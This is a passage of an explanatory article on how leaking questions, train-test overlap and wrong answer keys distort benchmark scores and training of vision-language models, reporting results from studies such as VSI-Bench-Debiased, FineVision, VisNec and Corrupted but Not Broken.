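More than 1.6 points of the improvement may have come from the video. After training, the model might estimate a dishwasher's size from the video when it has one and guess the usual size when it doesn't, and get the point either way. But the scores are little evidence that it does, because a model that learned only which answers are common could have improved nearly as much.

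### Removing the predictable questions

The bias scores are also useful for choosing which questions to drop. In *iterative bias pruning*, a program removes a batch of the questions with the highest scores, reruns the stress test on the rest, and repeats until it has removed a set number of questions or no high scores remain. It has to rerun the test because removing questions changes the patterns in those that remain. For example, if it removes enough questions with the answer "2", "3" may become the best guess.

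VSI-Bench-Debiased, the pruned version that Brown and colleagues released, came from a simpler method. They wrote filters by hand for each type of question, based on statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. These are LLaVA-Video-7B's scores on both versions:

| Test version | Fine-tuned on similar questions? | With video | Blind | Difference |
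|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Original | yes | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased | no | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Debiased | yes | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The filters targeted questions that are easy to guess, so the blind score was bound to fall. The difference between the two scores is more informative. For the fine-tuned model, it grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The remaining questions therefore depend more on the video, at least for this model. Among the seven models tested, the difference grew substantially only for the two with the highest blind scores, and it shrank slightly for another.

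Automatic pruning helped less. When it worked within each question type and removed as many questions as the hand-written filters did, the difference reached 14.1 to 14.7 points. A milder version that removed a fifth of the questions did about as well as random removal. Pruning on MMMU also did about as well as random removal, which is unsurprising because the stress test had found little there.

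Pruning also has drawbacks. The hand-written filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the new test measures a different mix of skills. The choice of questions also depends heavily on the method. Brown and colleagues compared the questions their language model picked with those a simpler statistical program picked, and only 68 of the 1,132 questions picked by either were picked by both. They haven't rerun the stress test on the debiased version, so that version may contain new patterns.

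### Is it cheating to know how tall a refrigerator is?

Brown and colleagues count any pattern as a shortcut, "regardless of origin", if it makes the image unnecessary in a task meant to measure visual understanding. By this definition, knowing the usual height of a refrigerator is as much a shortcut as knowing that "2" is a common answer in VSI-Bench. In the stress test's results on object size, dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model that gives the average is nearly always close. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so the average is little help.

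The opposing case is that people use such knowledge whenever they look at something. An object of height H at distance d produces an image of height

h ≈ fH / d

where f depends on the camera. A full-size refrigerator four metres away and a half-size model two metres away look equally tall in a photo. Nobody can work out the height from the image alone without knowing the distance or the size of something in the scene. A viewer who assumes that a refrigerator is a normal one isn't avoiding the visual task, because that assumption is part of how to do it.

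Removing every true regularity would also make a test unrealistic. For a question about the colour of a banana, for example, Goyal and colleagues' workers struggled to find a second photo with a different answer because nearly all the bananas were yellow. A test with equal numbers of yellow and non-yellow bananas would penalise a model for correctly expecting most bananas to be yellow. VSI-Bench-Debiased has a milder form of this problem. Its filters tend to keep objects of unusual size, so a sensible guess does worse there than it would in a real home.

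Wang and colleagues argue that whether a detail gives away the answer depends on the question. A chest tube in an X-ray may be the finding the question is about, or it may reveal a diagnosis the model should have reached from the lungs. A patient's age may be a giveaway in one case and necessary clinical information in another.

Much of the disagreement is about what a score is supposed to show. A model's knowledge of refrigerators should count if the claim is that it will usually be right about refrigerators in ordinary kitchens, but the points it earns that way are inflation if the claim is that it can measure objects from images. The frequency of "2" in VSI-Bench is harder to defend under either claim, since a user's room may contain any number of chairs. For regularities that do hold in the world, a designer can keep the typical cases and add exceptions, such as a refrigerator half the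 usual height. A model that relies only on the average will get the exceptions wrong, while one that combines its knowledge with the image may get them right.

### New questions about the same images

Another way to study the effect of wording is to keep the images the same and change the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, June 2026) took 540 images from 21 existing test sets and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. Gemini wrote three of them from the image together with either the original question or a series of simpler questions about details. It wrote the fourth from the image alone, so that no wording from the original could carry over.

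All eleven models scored lowest on the questions written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9%, and Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open model, fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues take the drop as a first sign that models rely on the text of familiar questions, but note that the new questions might simply be harder.

Their own blind runs favour the second explanation. Without images, the six open models they tested scored only 5% to 9% on the *original* questions. Even if the new wording had removed every clue to the answer, it could have lowered these models' scores by about 9 points at most, but they fell by 25 to 40. The new questions also ask about different things in the image. On a five-point scale of difficulty, a language model rated the originals at 2.5 on average and the image-only questions at 4.1.

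Gemini often got its own questions wrong too. Human reviewers corrected 231 of the 540 answers it wrote for the image-only version, or 43%, compared with 12% to 22% for the other three. Writing from the image removed the source text, which leaks come from but which had also helped the writer get the answers right.

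## When training and test data share a source

A test question whose wording gives no clues can still be easy for a model that has trained on it. This is train-test overlap, the presence of test material in the training data. It depends on what a particular model trained on, so the same question can be a fair test for some models and not others. Answer leakage, in contrast, is in the question itself and can help any model that reads it. A blind run can miss overlap, because a model may need the photo to recognise the question and recall its answer.

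### Four degrees of overlap

Suppose a test shows the frisbee photo and asks "What colour is the dog?" The training data could overlap with this question to four different degrees.

| Shared with the test | Example of a training item |
|---|---|
| Image | The frisbee photo with "Is the grass long?" |
| Image and question | The frisbee photo with "What colour is the dog?" |
| Source text | "What is the brown dog catching?", written from the same caption |
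| Template or generator | A photo of a cat with "What colour is the cat?", written by the same program |

Training on the identical question gives the model the test answer. So does training on the question about what the brown dog is catching, which asks for something else but contains that answer in its wording. The cat question reveals nothing about this dog, and many people would consider training on it ordinary practice. A shared template matters most when the answers follow patterns. In VSI-Bench, for example, training on questions from the test's templates raised a model's score nearly as much without the video as with it.

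Automatic generation makes shared source texts and templates common. A language model can write dozens of questions from one caption, and many teams start from the same public captions: COCO-QA, WeaQA, VQ2A and LLaVA all used COCO's. Suppose a program writes five questions per caption, and the builder randomly assigns 80% of all questions to training and 20% to the test. For any test question, the chance that at least one of the other four from its caption is in the training data is

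1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998

Keeping all questions about an image on the same side of the split prevents this within one dataset, but not between two datasets that use the same captions.

Training and test questions written by people can also share images. FineVision includes 1,793 questions about 313 of the 315 images in the radiology set of Lau and colleagues. Almost any question held back for testing must therefore be about a scan that is also in the FineVision training set.

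A search for duplicate images would find those scans, but it would miss different photos of the same subject. In Encyclopedic-VQA, a training question and a test question can come from the same Wikipedia article and use different photos of the same church. A search for duplicate text misses questions that are worded differently. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), which is about text-only models, points out that such overlap can arise by accident, for example when a model trains on synthetic questions that closely mirror those in a test. Neither search works when the questions share only a template, because the photos and the objects in the questions can all be different.

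### Searching for shared images

To look for test images in FineVision, Wiedmann and colleagues used an encoder designed to detect copies. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives nearly the same list to a photo and a slightly cropped or brightened version of it. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

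which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The team compared every training image with the images in 66 public test sets and flagged it if its closest match scored at least 0.95.

No threshold separates copies from other images perfectly. Some pairs just above 0.95 were charts made from the same template with different numbers, while some hand drawings that should have matched fell just below it. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) measured how many copies such a search misses when it uses a different encoder, CLIP. At the same threshold, the search found every unaltered copy in a sample of 5,000 photos, but only 16% of copies that the team had cropped, rotated, blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered. Some of these alterations, such as inverted colours, are probably rare in real datasets, and a dedicated copy detector may do better.

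Wiedmann and colleagues then trained a small vision-language model on FineVision and on three older collections, with and without the flagged images, and averaged its scores over 11 tests.

| Collection | Images (millions) | Flagged | Drop after removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 | 3.05% | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 | 2.15% | 2.7 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 | 2.29% | 3.7 |
| FineVision | 17.3 | 1.02% | 1.6 |

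FineVision has the lowest rate partly because it is so large. Its 1.02% comes to about 176,000 flagged images, nearly three times as many as in The Cauldron. The rate also doesn't show what share of each test those images cover, which matters more for the scores.

The drops suggest that overlap had inflated the averages by a few points, but memorised answers may not account for all of the loss. Removing the flagged images also removes useful practice, such as charts in the same style as the test's. Removing an equal number of similar images that aren't in any test would show how much this matters, but Wiedmann and colleagues don't report doing so. The drops also don't follow the overlap rates closely, since The Cauldron has the highest rate and Cambrian-7M the largest drop. The inflation could also be larger than the drops suggest, because the search misses altered copies and shared source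 texts.

Overlap doesn't explain why FineVision did best. Its lead over Cambrian-7M grew from about 5 points to about 7 after the team removed the flagged images. However, the published dataset still contains those images, because the team didn't consider a match proof of contamination, so users who want them out have to filter the data themselves.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, checked both of its training sets against all the tests and removed overlap before its main comparison. One set was about 10 million examples from an existing collection, MAmmoTH-VL. The other was a version of those examples that the team had filtered, rebalanced and supplemented with synthetic data. At the 2-billion-parameter size, the curated data raised the average over 20 tests by 11.7 points, and copied test images are unlikely to explain much of that. But the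 design doesn't measure the effect of overlap, because neither model trained on the overlapping examples.

It also does not rule out gains from training on similar questions. Scores rose by an average of 15.4 points on the 11 tests whose formats had guided the choice of data or the writing of synthetic questions, compared with 7.2 on the other nine. But most of the extra gain came from four tests of locating objects. The average gain on the other seven of the 11 was only 4.8 points, so there is little sign that imitating a test's format helps in general.

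### Comparing seen and unseen images

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to compare a finished model's scores on test images that were and weren't in its training data. Ramos and colleagues searched LAION, a set of about 400 million web images with alt text, for images from five well-known datasets. The share they found ranged from 1.8% for Flickr30k to 10.7% for OpenImages. They then had a model trained on LAION pick the right caption out of 31,783 for each photo it was shown from Flickr30k. It succeeded for 45.55% of the photos with an identical copy in LAION and 36.00% of those without one, a difference of 9.55 points.

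The two groups contain different photos, though. Photos that spread across the web may be clearer or more typical, and so easier to match with a caption. For near-identical copies, the difference was only 1.85 points, within the variation between repeated samples.

Overlap can also lower a score. In ImageNet, 778 validation photos had an identical copy in the training set under a different label. Two classifiers trained on that set got 29% and 31% of these photos right, compared with 83% and 85% of a random sample. They had probably learned the training label, which counted as wrong in validation. Photos with two labels are also likely to be ambiguous, so they might have been hard even without the overlap.

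In *MindVLM*, a study that used brain scans to guide image captioning, Yin, Wang and Ding (2026) found no benefit from overlap between training and test data. Their 1,000 test photos came from COCO, as did many of LLaVA-1.5's training images. They matched image numbers against LLaVA's public training list and found that the model had trained on 232 of the test photos. They scored the model's descriptions against COCO's captions, which were also the source of some of LLaVA's training text.

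If LLaVA had memorised the captions, its descriptions of the 232 photos should have shared more exact phrases with those captions. On BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of four words, it scored 11.74 on photos it had trained on and 13.19 on the rest. The difference of −1.45 has a 95% interval from −3.94 to +1.17, so it isn't statistically significant. On CIDEr, which gives more weight to informative words, the model scored about 15 points lower on the photos it had trained on, a significant difference.

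Training on a photo is unlikely to make a model worse at describing it. Yin and colleagues think that LLaVA's training photos were harder to describe because its developers chose scenes with many objects. This extra difficulty would also hide a modest benefit from memorisation. The unseen photos may not be entirely new to the model, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which images trained LLaVA's image encoder. Such comparisons can reveal a large effect of overlap, but a small one is hard to separate from a difference in difficulty.

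### Retraining without the duplicates

The study that most clearly separates memorisation from difficulty covers a related task, rating image captions. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn this task from human ratings. One of them, Pearl, trains on a dataset that contains 68.4% of the samples in another dataset's test set, almost always with identical ratings.

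The team trained Pearl with and without the duplicates and measured how well it ranked captions compared with people, on a scale where 100 is close to perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Having the duplicates in training raised its score by 6.4 points on the duplicated test samples and by 1.2 points on samples with new images. The second figure reflects the general benefit of more data, so the part specific to duplicates is

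6.4 − 1.2 = 5.2 points

with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 6.4. As a further check, the team left the duplicates in and removed the same number of similar samples instead. Pearl kept its whole advantage on the duplicates, so a smaller training set can't explain the result.

The same method found a specific gain of only 0.3 points for another model, DENEB, with an interval that includes zero, although DENEB's training data contained half of the same test. One reason is that Pearl's training set stores a duplicated caption 6.4 times on average, once for each person's rating, while DENEB's stores it once. Pearl's advantage on the duplicates also grew with each pass through the data, from 2.5 points after the first to 10.4.

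Zhang and colleagues also compared samples that shared only an image with the training data to samples that didn't share one. Excluding captions with the lowest possible rating, which are too easy to be informative, Pearl's gain was 2.6 points on the first group and 2.2 on the second. Sharing only the image doesn't seem to have helped, though the sample is too small to rule out an effect of a few points. If this also holds for question answering, many of the images flagged in FineVision may do little harm unless their questions or source texts also match the test's.

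### Training on a test on purpose

In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions with their answers, then tested them on edited images. In one example, the model must give the speed limit on a road. An image generator redraws the scene with a different number on the sign, changing the correct option from 35 to 45. A model that reads the sign should get both versions right, while one that has memorised the answer should get the new one wrong.

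The team discarded edited images that didn't clearly support the new answer, which left just under 500 of MMStar's 1,500 questions. These are the results for two models after a light form of fine-tuning on MMStar:

| Model | Passes over the test | Original images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 37.8 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1 | 52.5 | 44.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3 | 54.3 | 38.2 |
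| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0 | 62.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1 | 78.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 96.0 | 63.6 |

After three passes, Qwen2-VL's score had risen by 34 points on the original images and fallen by almost 15 on the edited ones.

Rewording the questions didn't prevent this. After three passes of training on paraphrases that shared few words with the originals, LLaVA scored 62.2 on the original questions, higher than after training on the originals. A search for matching text would have missed these paraphrases. A blind run, which leaves out the images, could also miss the memorisation. After three passes of ordinary fine-tuning, LLaVA's score rose 13 points with images but fell from 19.4 to 8.7 without them.

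These gains are close to a worst case, because the models trained only on the test and the team chose learning rates to raise the scores. In a more realistic trial, the researchers mixed another test, RealWorldQA, into LLaVA's 665,000 ordinary training examples and trained for a single pass. The model scored 51.8, versus 52.1 without the test questions. One exposure in a large mixture did not inflate the score, at least for this fairly small model.

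Park and colleagues still count that model as contaminated because it scored 1.8 points lower on the edited images than on the originals. The difference is only eight of 440 questions, which is weak evidence. Their rule can also miss contamination, because the edited images are often clearer than the originals. In MMStar, the untrained LLaVA scored 31 points higher on the edited images. A model could therefore memorise many answers, still score higher on the edited images, and pass.

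### Testing models with secret training data

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour. Many available tests look only for memorised text. In a trial for *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam questions, three leading models received an image and the first 35% of its question and had to write the rest. The trial found no strong evidence of memorisation, even when the prompt named the exam and year, but the models often didn't try to reproduce the question. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) compared models' answers with the wording of the questions and found little overlap, but notes that heavy paraphrasing could escape the check. *MMBench-Live* (2026) tested whether a model is more confident about an original question than about a paraphrase, a method that can't identify leaked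 images.

A model can learn which answer goes with a photo without being able to reproduce the question. Park and colleagues tried three methods that detect contamination by looking for memorised text, and all three did poorly even on models the team had deliberately contaminated.

Edited images avoid this problem but introduce another, because a model may repeat the old answer from general knowledge. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) paired ordinary images with versions edited to change a familiar number, such as how many legs an animal has. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary images and gave the same answer for 131 of them after the edit. A model that expects a dog to have four legs could do this without having trained on the test.

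*Chartographer* (2026) found the same behaviour with charts. After the data in a chart changed, some models, including commercial ones, kept their old answers and justified them with facts that fitted the original chart. They may have memorised the chart or known the facts from elsewhere. A chart of invented figures would be a better test, because models couldn't get the old answer from general knowledge.

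## What flawed pairs do to the models trained on them

Training on a test question mostly helps a model with that question. Questions that leak their answers and wrong answer keys can do wider damage, because every triple adjusts parameters that the model uses for all other images. The harm is clear when a large share of the answer keys are wrong. The harm from leakage is harder to measure, because filtering out leaking questions also changes the training set's size and difficulty.

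### What training rewards

In instruction tuning, the loss on a triple depends only on the probability the model assigns to the answer key. For the question "What is the dog doing as it catches the frisbee?", a model might assign the key a probability of 0.98 without the photo. The loss is then 0.02, so training on the item wastes computation and changes almost nothing in the model.

Questions with a pattern that the model hasn't learned yet are riskier. If "2" is the answer to most counting questions, a model can reduce its loss by learning to say "2", which leaves less to gain from learning to count. Brown and colleagues' video model probably learned similar shortcuts, since fine-tuning on VSI-Bench's templates raised its score almost as much without the video as with it.

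If the key contradicts the image, such as "cat" for a photo of a dog, training makes the correct answer less probable. The model can fit the key only by memorising the item or by giving less weight to the image.

Reinforcement learning compares each response with the average for the same question. If every response is right, none beats the average and the model doesn't change, so a question that the model always guesses correctly is harmless. If it guesses correctly half the time, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guesses, even if that reasoning never mentions the picture. A wrong answer key has no effect if no response matches it, but if one does, training reinforces the mistake.

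Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, argue that final answers alone make it hard to separate relevant evidence from cues that merely accompany it. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered yes when asked whether some men were assembling parts of a building, basing its answer on the scaffolding and the men's clothes. The team trained this model on 641 questions and tested it on SpuriVerse, a set of questions built around such misleading cues. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its score from 37.5% to 34.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 44.5%. But the untrained model reached 47.4% when the prompt told it to reason step by step, so the gain isn't strong evidence that reinforcement learning removes shortcuts.

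### The case for large, imperfect sets

Strict cleaning also removes good examples and rare subjects, and flawed data can still be useful. A model trained on VQ2A's alt-text triples scored 56.5% on VQA2.0, although about a third of the triples were faulty. Training on VisualWebInstruct also raised scores, although a language model had supplied many of its answers.

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, measured what more machine-written text adds. They used a small captioning model to describe five million images and trained vision-language models on the results. For the smallest of these, the average over 12 tests was 55.5 without the captions, 59.7 with one million of them and 62.0 with all five million. They also kept the images of an older million-caption set and replaced only its captions, which raised the average from 56.7 to 58.7. Better captions for the same images therefore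 helped about as much as five times as many images. (These were captions, not questions, so the balance may differ for question-answer pairs.)

Some of the gains from synthetic data also hold up on stricter tests. *20/20 Vision Language Models* reports a gain of 11.7 points on public tests and 11.3 points on DatBench, a suite by the company that wrote the paper. DatBench leaves out questions solvable without the image and tries to exclude mislabelled ones, so better guessing from text can't explain much of the gain there. But the company changed the training data in several ways at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing bad items.

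### When the reward leaks

Xing and colleagues also directly compared leaking and filtered questions. They use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes image captions. A text-only language model answers multiple-choice questions using only the caption, and the share of right answers is the reward. If a question gives away its own answer, the language model gets it right even from a poor caption, so the reward no longer distinguishes good captions from bad ones.

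To remove such questions, the team had a small vision-language model answer each one four times with the image and four times without it. They kept the questions that the model usually got right with the image and usually got wrong without it. They then trained one captioning model on 20,000 of the kept questions and another on 20,000 of the discarded ones. The model trained on discarded questions scored about 1.1 points lower on average across five tests.

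The loss of 1.1 points is small. The captioning model averaged 40.6 on the same tests before training, and versions trained on 20,000 images with filtered questions reached 48.0 to 48.5, so the leaking questions seem to have provided most of the benefit. Xing and colleagues note that their filter was strict and that some discarded questions leaked slightly or hardly at all. The filter also discarded questions that the small model got wrong even with the image. Some of those probably had wrong answer keys, so leakage may not account for the whole loss.

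The two sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference in results. However, the captioning model never received the questions, so it couldn't learn to exploit their wording. The experiment measures the damage from an unreliable reward, and flawed pairs might do more damage to a model trained to answer the questions directly.

### Dropping what a text-only model can answer

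Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, trained a model to answer questions from Video-R1-260K, a collection of 116,248 questions about videos and 146,823 about images. They gave GPT-5-mini the text of each question without the video or image and kept the 181,710 questions (69.1%) it got wrong.

The video questions were much easier to guess. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model the team later trained, answered every question ten times from the text alone. It was right at least once for 74.5% of the video questions, compared with 33.4% of the image questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because video questions are expensive to write by hand, so dataset builders more often use language models to write them.

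The team trained the model with reinforcement learning on the questions they had kept, and tried two stricter filters that combined the judgements of three models. The table shows average scores on three video tests, by the number of frames the model received from each video.

| Further training data | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| All 263,071 questions | 52.0 | 53.9 | 53.3 |
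| 181,710 questions | 56.8 | 58.5 | 59.5 |
| 160,837 questions (stricter) | 57.0 | 58.9 | – |
| 147,850 questions (strictest) | 55.7 | 58.2 | – |

The model trained on the filtered set scored 4.8, 4.6 and 6.2 points higher than the model trained on the full set. It scored only 2.2 to 2.4 points higher than the model without further training. The rest of the lead, nearly half or more, came from the full set making the model worse.

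Supervised training, rather than leaking questions, may explain much of the full-set model's lower scores. Those scores come from Video-R1, a system that another team had already published, whose training also included a supervised stage on 165,000 worked examples. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only supervised training did even worse at 16 and 32 frames, scoring 50.9 and 53.2. A fair comparison would use exactly the same training for the full and filtered sets.

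Some of the test questions can also be answered without the video. GPT-5-mini, given no video, scored 45.2% on VideoMME, 37.9% on VideoMMMU and 53.3% on MMVU, where random guessing would give 25.0%, 9.8% and 19.8%. MMVU, which has the highest blind score, accounts for two thirds of the filtered model's lead over Video-R1 at 64 frames. The filtered model scored 65.6 on MMVU and Video-R1 scored 53.2, a gap of 12.4 points, compared with gaps of 2.2 and 4.0 points on the other two tests.

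Zhang and colleagues partly address this by reporting scores on only the questions GPT-5-mini missed without the video. On those questions, the filtered model still beat Video-R1 by 3.5 to 5.0 points and the untrained model by 1.6 to 3.2. So the improvement isn't only better guessing, although a luckier or stronger text-only model would get some of these questions right.

### Scoring how much the image helps

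Sorting questions by whether a text-only model gets them right ignores whether the image would have helped. Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, measure this directly. They compute the model's loss on the recorded answer twice, once with the image hidden and once with it visible, and subtract:

S = L(answer | question) − L(answer | question, image)

For a one-word answer, S is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If a model gives "brown" a probability of 0.3 from the question about the dog's colour alone and 0.9 with the photo, then S is log(0.9/0.3), or 1.1. A score near zero means the image made little difference, and a negative score means it made the recorded answer less likely.

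Dong and colleagues give an example that scored −1.21. Its answer keys wrongly describe an indoor scene as outdoors and place a happy woman on the left of a picture that contains no woman. Another example, with questions such as whether a cow's horn is large or small, scored 0.21. A third, which scored 3.47, requires descriptions of regions identified only by their coordinates, and nobody could guess the answers.

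The score can misjudge a triple. The photo of the dog on grass would probably make "in a park" more likely, so that triple would get a positive score even though nobody can confirm the answer. A triple with a correct answer can also get a negative score if the model misreads the image. For example, a photo of a half-height refrigerator might make a model more confident that the refrigerator is the usual height. Filtering by this score could therefore remove some of the unusual cases that a model most needs to learn.

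Dong and colleagues sorted the questions in LLaVA-665K, a common instruction-tuning set, into 20 groups by similarity. They dropped items with scores of zero or below and took the highest-scoring ones from each group, 98,000 in all, or 15% of the set. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on this subset and on others of the same size. The table gives the average over ten tests as a percentage of the score after training on the full set.

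| How the 15% was chosen | Relative score |
|---|---|
| At random | 94.2% |
| Highest loss with the image | 94.0% |
| Highest loss without the image | 95.6% |
| Highest S overall | 97.0% |
| Highest S within each group | 100.2% |

Scoring the items and training on the subset took 23 GPU-hours, compared with 76 for training on everything. The model trained on the subset did slightly worse than the one trained on the full set on six of the ten tests, including VQAv2 and GQA, but its gains on the other four offset those losses.

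On Vision-Flan, a set of 186,000 examples covering 191 tasks, training on the chosen 15% gave 115.8% of the full set's performance, compared with 96.7% for a random 15%. ScienceQA rose from 55.6 to 74.5 and GQA from 46.0 to 57.1. But VQAv2 fell from 69.6 to 65.0, and POPE, which tests for invented objects, fell from 85.7 to 82.0. Both tests depend heavily on basic recognition, so it isn't clear that the selected data made the model better at using images in general.

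### Leakage, difficulty or size

These gains could come from removing leaks, from using harder questions or from using fewer questions. Size is an unlikely explanation for Dong and colleagues' gains, because performance fell when they cut the data at random. Zhang and colleagues had no random subset for comparison, but size may hardly have mattered in their case. They trained for 700 steps, so if each of their eight graphics processors handled one question per step, the model trained on only about 5,600 questions.

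Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Questions that GPT-5-mini can answer from text are often easy with the video too, and a model learns nothing through reinforcement learning from questions it always answers correctly. Filtering out the text-answerable questions therefore gives the model more questions it can learn from at each step, whether or not leakage does any harm. Zhang and colleagues could have separated the effects of difficulty and leakage by also testing the removal of an equal number of questions that are easy with the video but hard to guess without it.

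Dong and colleagues' table contains a rough test of leakage. Choosing items with the highest loss *without* the image excludes nearly everything that is easy to guess, but it beat random selection by only 1.4 points. IFD, an older method that also relies on text-only loss, did worse than random, at 92.1%. Choosing items where the image also helps the model predict the answer added another 4.6 points. This excludes items with wrong answer keys, or with answers that nobody could find in the picture, because their loss is high with or without the image. Most of VisNec's advantage may therefore come from avoiding label noise and items too hard to learn from, rather than from avoiding leaks.

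If so, a filter that uses only the text leaves much of the problem in place. Zhang and colleagues' filter, like PMC-VQA's text-only filter, probably raised the share of wrong answer keys. Their strictest filter did worse than the two milder ones. They attribute this to a loss of variety, but a higher share of wrong answer keys would have the same effect.

### Training on deliberately false answers

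The most direct evidence on wrong keys comes from Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted but Not Broken*. They took 100,000 examples from LLaVA-665K and had GPT-4o replace some of the answers with false ones. The false answers had to sound plausible to someone without the image and be clearly wrong to someone with it. For example, a lobster sandwich became a turkey sandwich. These are the results for a model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B:

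| Training data | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|
| 100,000 correct examples | 61.7 |
| 40,000 correct examples | 59.3 |
| 40,000 correct and 60,000 false examples | 39.1 |

Removing 60,000 examples lowered the score by 2.4 points, while replacing them with false ones lowered it by 22.6. At this error rate, a builder would do far better to discard the bad examples than to keep them to make the dataset larger.

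With half the answers false, the average score was 49.1, but the damage varied widely between tests. POPE fell from 84.3 to 62.9, while ScienceQA fell only from 75.5 to 74.0. The form of the answers may explain part of this difference. A false yes/no answer is always the opposite of the true one, so when half are false, the answers carry no information. False answers to "What game is this?" can be spread across badminton, squash and others, which leaves "tennis" as the most common answer for a photo of a tennis match even when half the answers are false. Above 50%, the false answer to a yes/no question becomes more common than the true one, which fits the steep fall in the average from 49.1 to 39.1 between 50% and 60% false.

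The model could still use images. When Gou and colleagues kept the answers correct for one question format, such as multiple choice, and falsified the others, the model did about as well on tests in that format as one trained on clean data. It seems to have learned to give wrong answers to certain kinds of request. GPT-4o needed the right answer to write a plausible wrong one, and a model that learns to do the same may still be using the image.

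The effect was also largely reversible. Switching off the 1.4% of parameters most specific to the false examples raised the score from 39.1 to 57.1. The team could also use the damaged model to clean its own data. They asked it whether the response in each example was correct, then continued training on the examples it was most confident about. For the model trained on half-false data, this raised the average from 49.1 to 60.2. The method worked for models with 3 billion parameters or more but not for one with 0.5 billion.

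Ordinary errors may be harder to undo than the false answers GPT-4o wrote. Those answers all followed the same instructions, so they may share a style that a model can learn to recognise. An ordinary error such as "in a park" looks just like a correct answer, and nothing in the photo lets a model check it.

### Random errors and copied errors

Answer keys written by a language model tend to repeat the same error across similar questions. Whether these repeated errors do more harm than random ones depends on how common they are and how training uses them. The clearest comparisons come from reinforcement learning on text and code, not images.

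Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs and rewarded it for passing tests. In the main experiment, they reversed the test results for all of the model's attempts at a problem with probability p, drawing again each time the problem came up. A reversal turns the training signal A into −A, so the average signal is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

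At p = 0.2, the average signal is 60% as strong but still points the right way. The final score was within a point of the clean result at error rates up to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%. (The test had only 90 problems. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.)

Errors by a model did more damage than random ones. When a small language model judged whether the programs would pass, instead of the tests being run, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for real tests and 0.487 before training. With a larger judge, it was 0.871. These are single runs, and the judges differed in how often they were wrong as well as in the kinds of errors they made. But a judge that consistently accepts a certain kind of bad program will keep rewarding it, whereas random reversals tend to cancel out.

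A wrong answer key is more like the faulty judge, because it is wrong every time the model trains on the question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested such fixed errors in mathematics by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers it had produced earlier. They found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in the data from previous work, which had suggested that such training does little harm, were actually right. After they removed those, training on the rest gave 8.5% to 10.0% lower accuracy than training on correct answers, and did no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. With 10% wrong answers, accuracy was 1.5% lower.

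Random numbers as answer keys did much worse, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% *below* where it had started. One reason may be how this kind of training scales rewards. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one of 16 responses happens to match a random key, its scaled reward is

(1 − 1/16) / √(1/16 × 15/16) ≈ 3.9

compared with 1.0 for each right answer when half the responses are right. A rare accident therefore gets nearly four times the weight of an ordinary success. The model's own mistakes at least resemble reasonable answers.

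When every answer key is wrong, random errors do more damage than copied ones. At the lower error rates of most real datasets, copied errors are probably worse, because a model is more likely to make the same mistake and be rewarded for it. Human errors can do similar harm. Zhu and Kang corrected a set of 600 database questions, 62% of which had wrong answers, and found that models trained on the uncorrected version were 5% to 12% less accurate.

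Copied errors are also easier to miss. A model that has learned GPT-4o's misreadings from its training data will earn points for repeating them on any test whose answer key GPT-4o wrote, so only tests with independently checked keys will reveal the damage.

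## A worked case: chest X-ray questions written from reports

A model may be able to answer a test's questions without the images, even when a radiologist has checked that the answer key is correct. ReXVQA, a set of chest X-ray questions from June 2025, is an example. Its builders gave the X-rays to both vision-language models and doctors and compared their scores. Another team then trained a small language model on the questions without the X-rays, and it outscored both the models and the doctors.

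### From report to question

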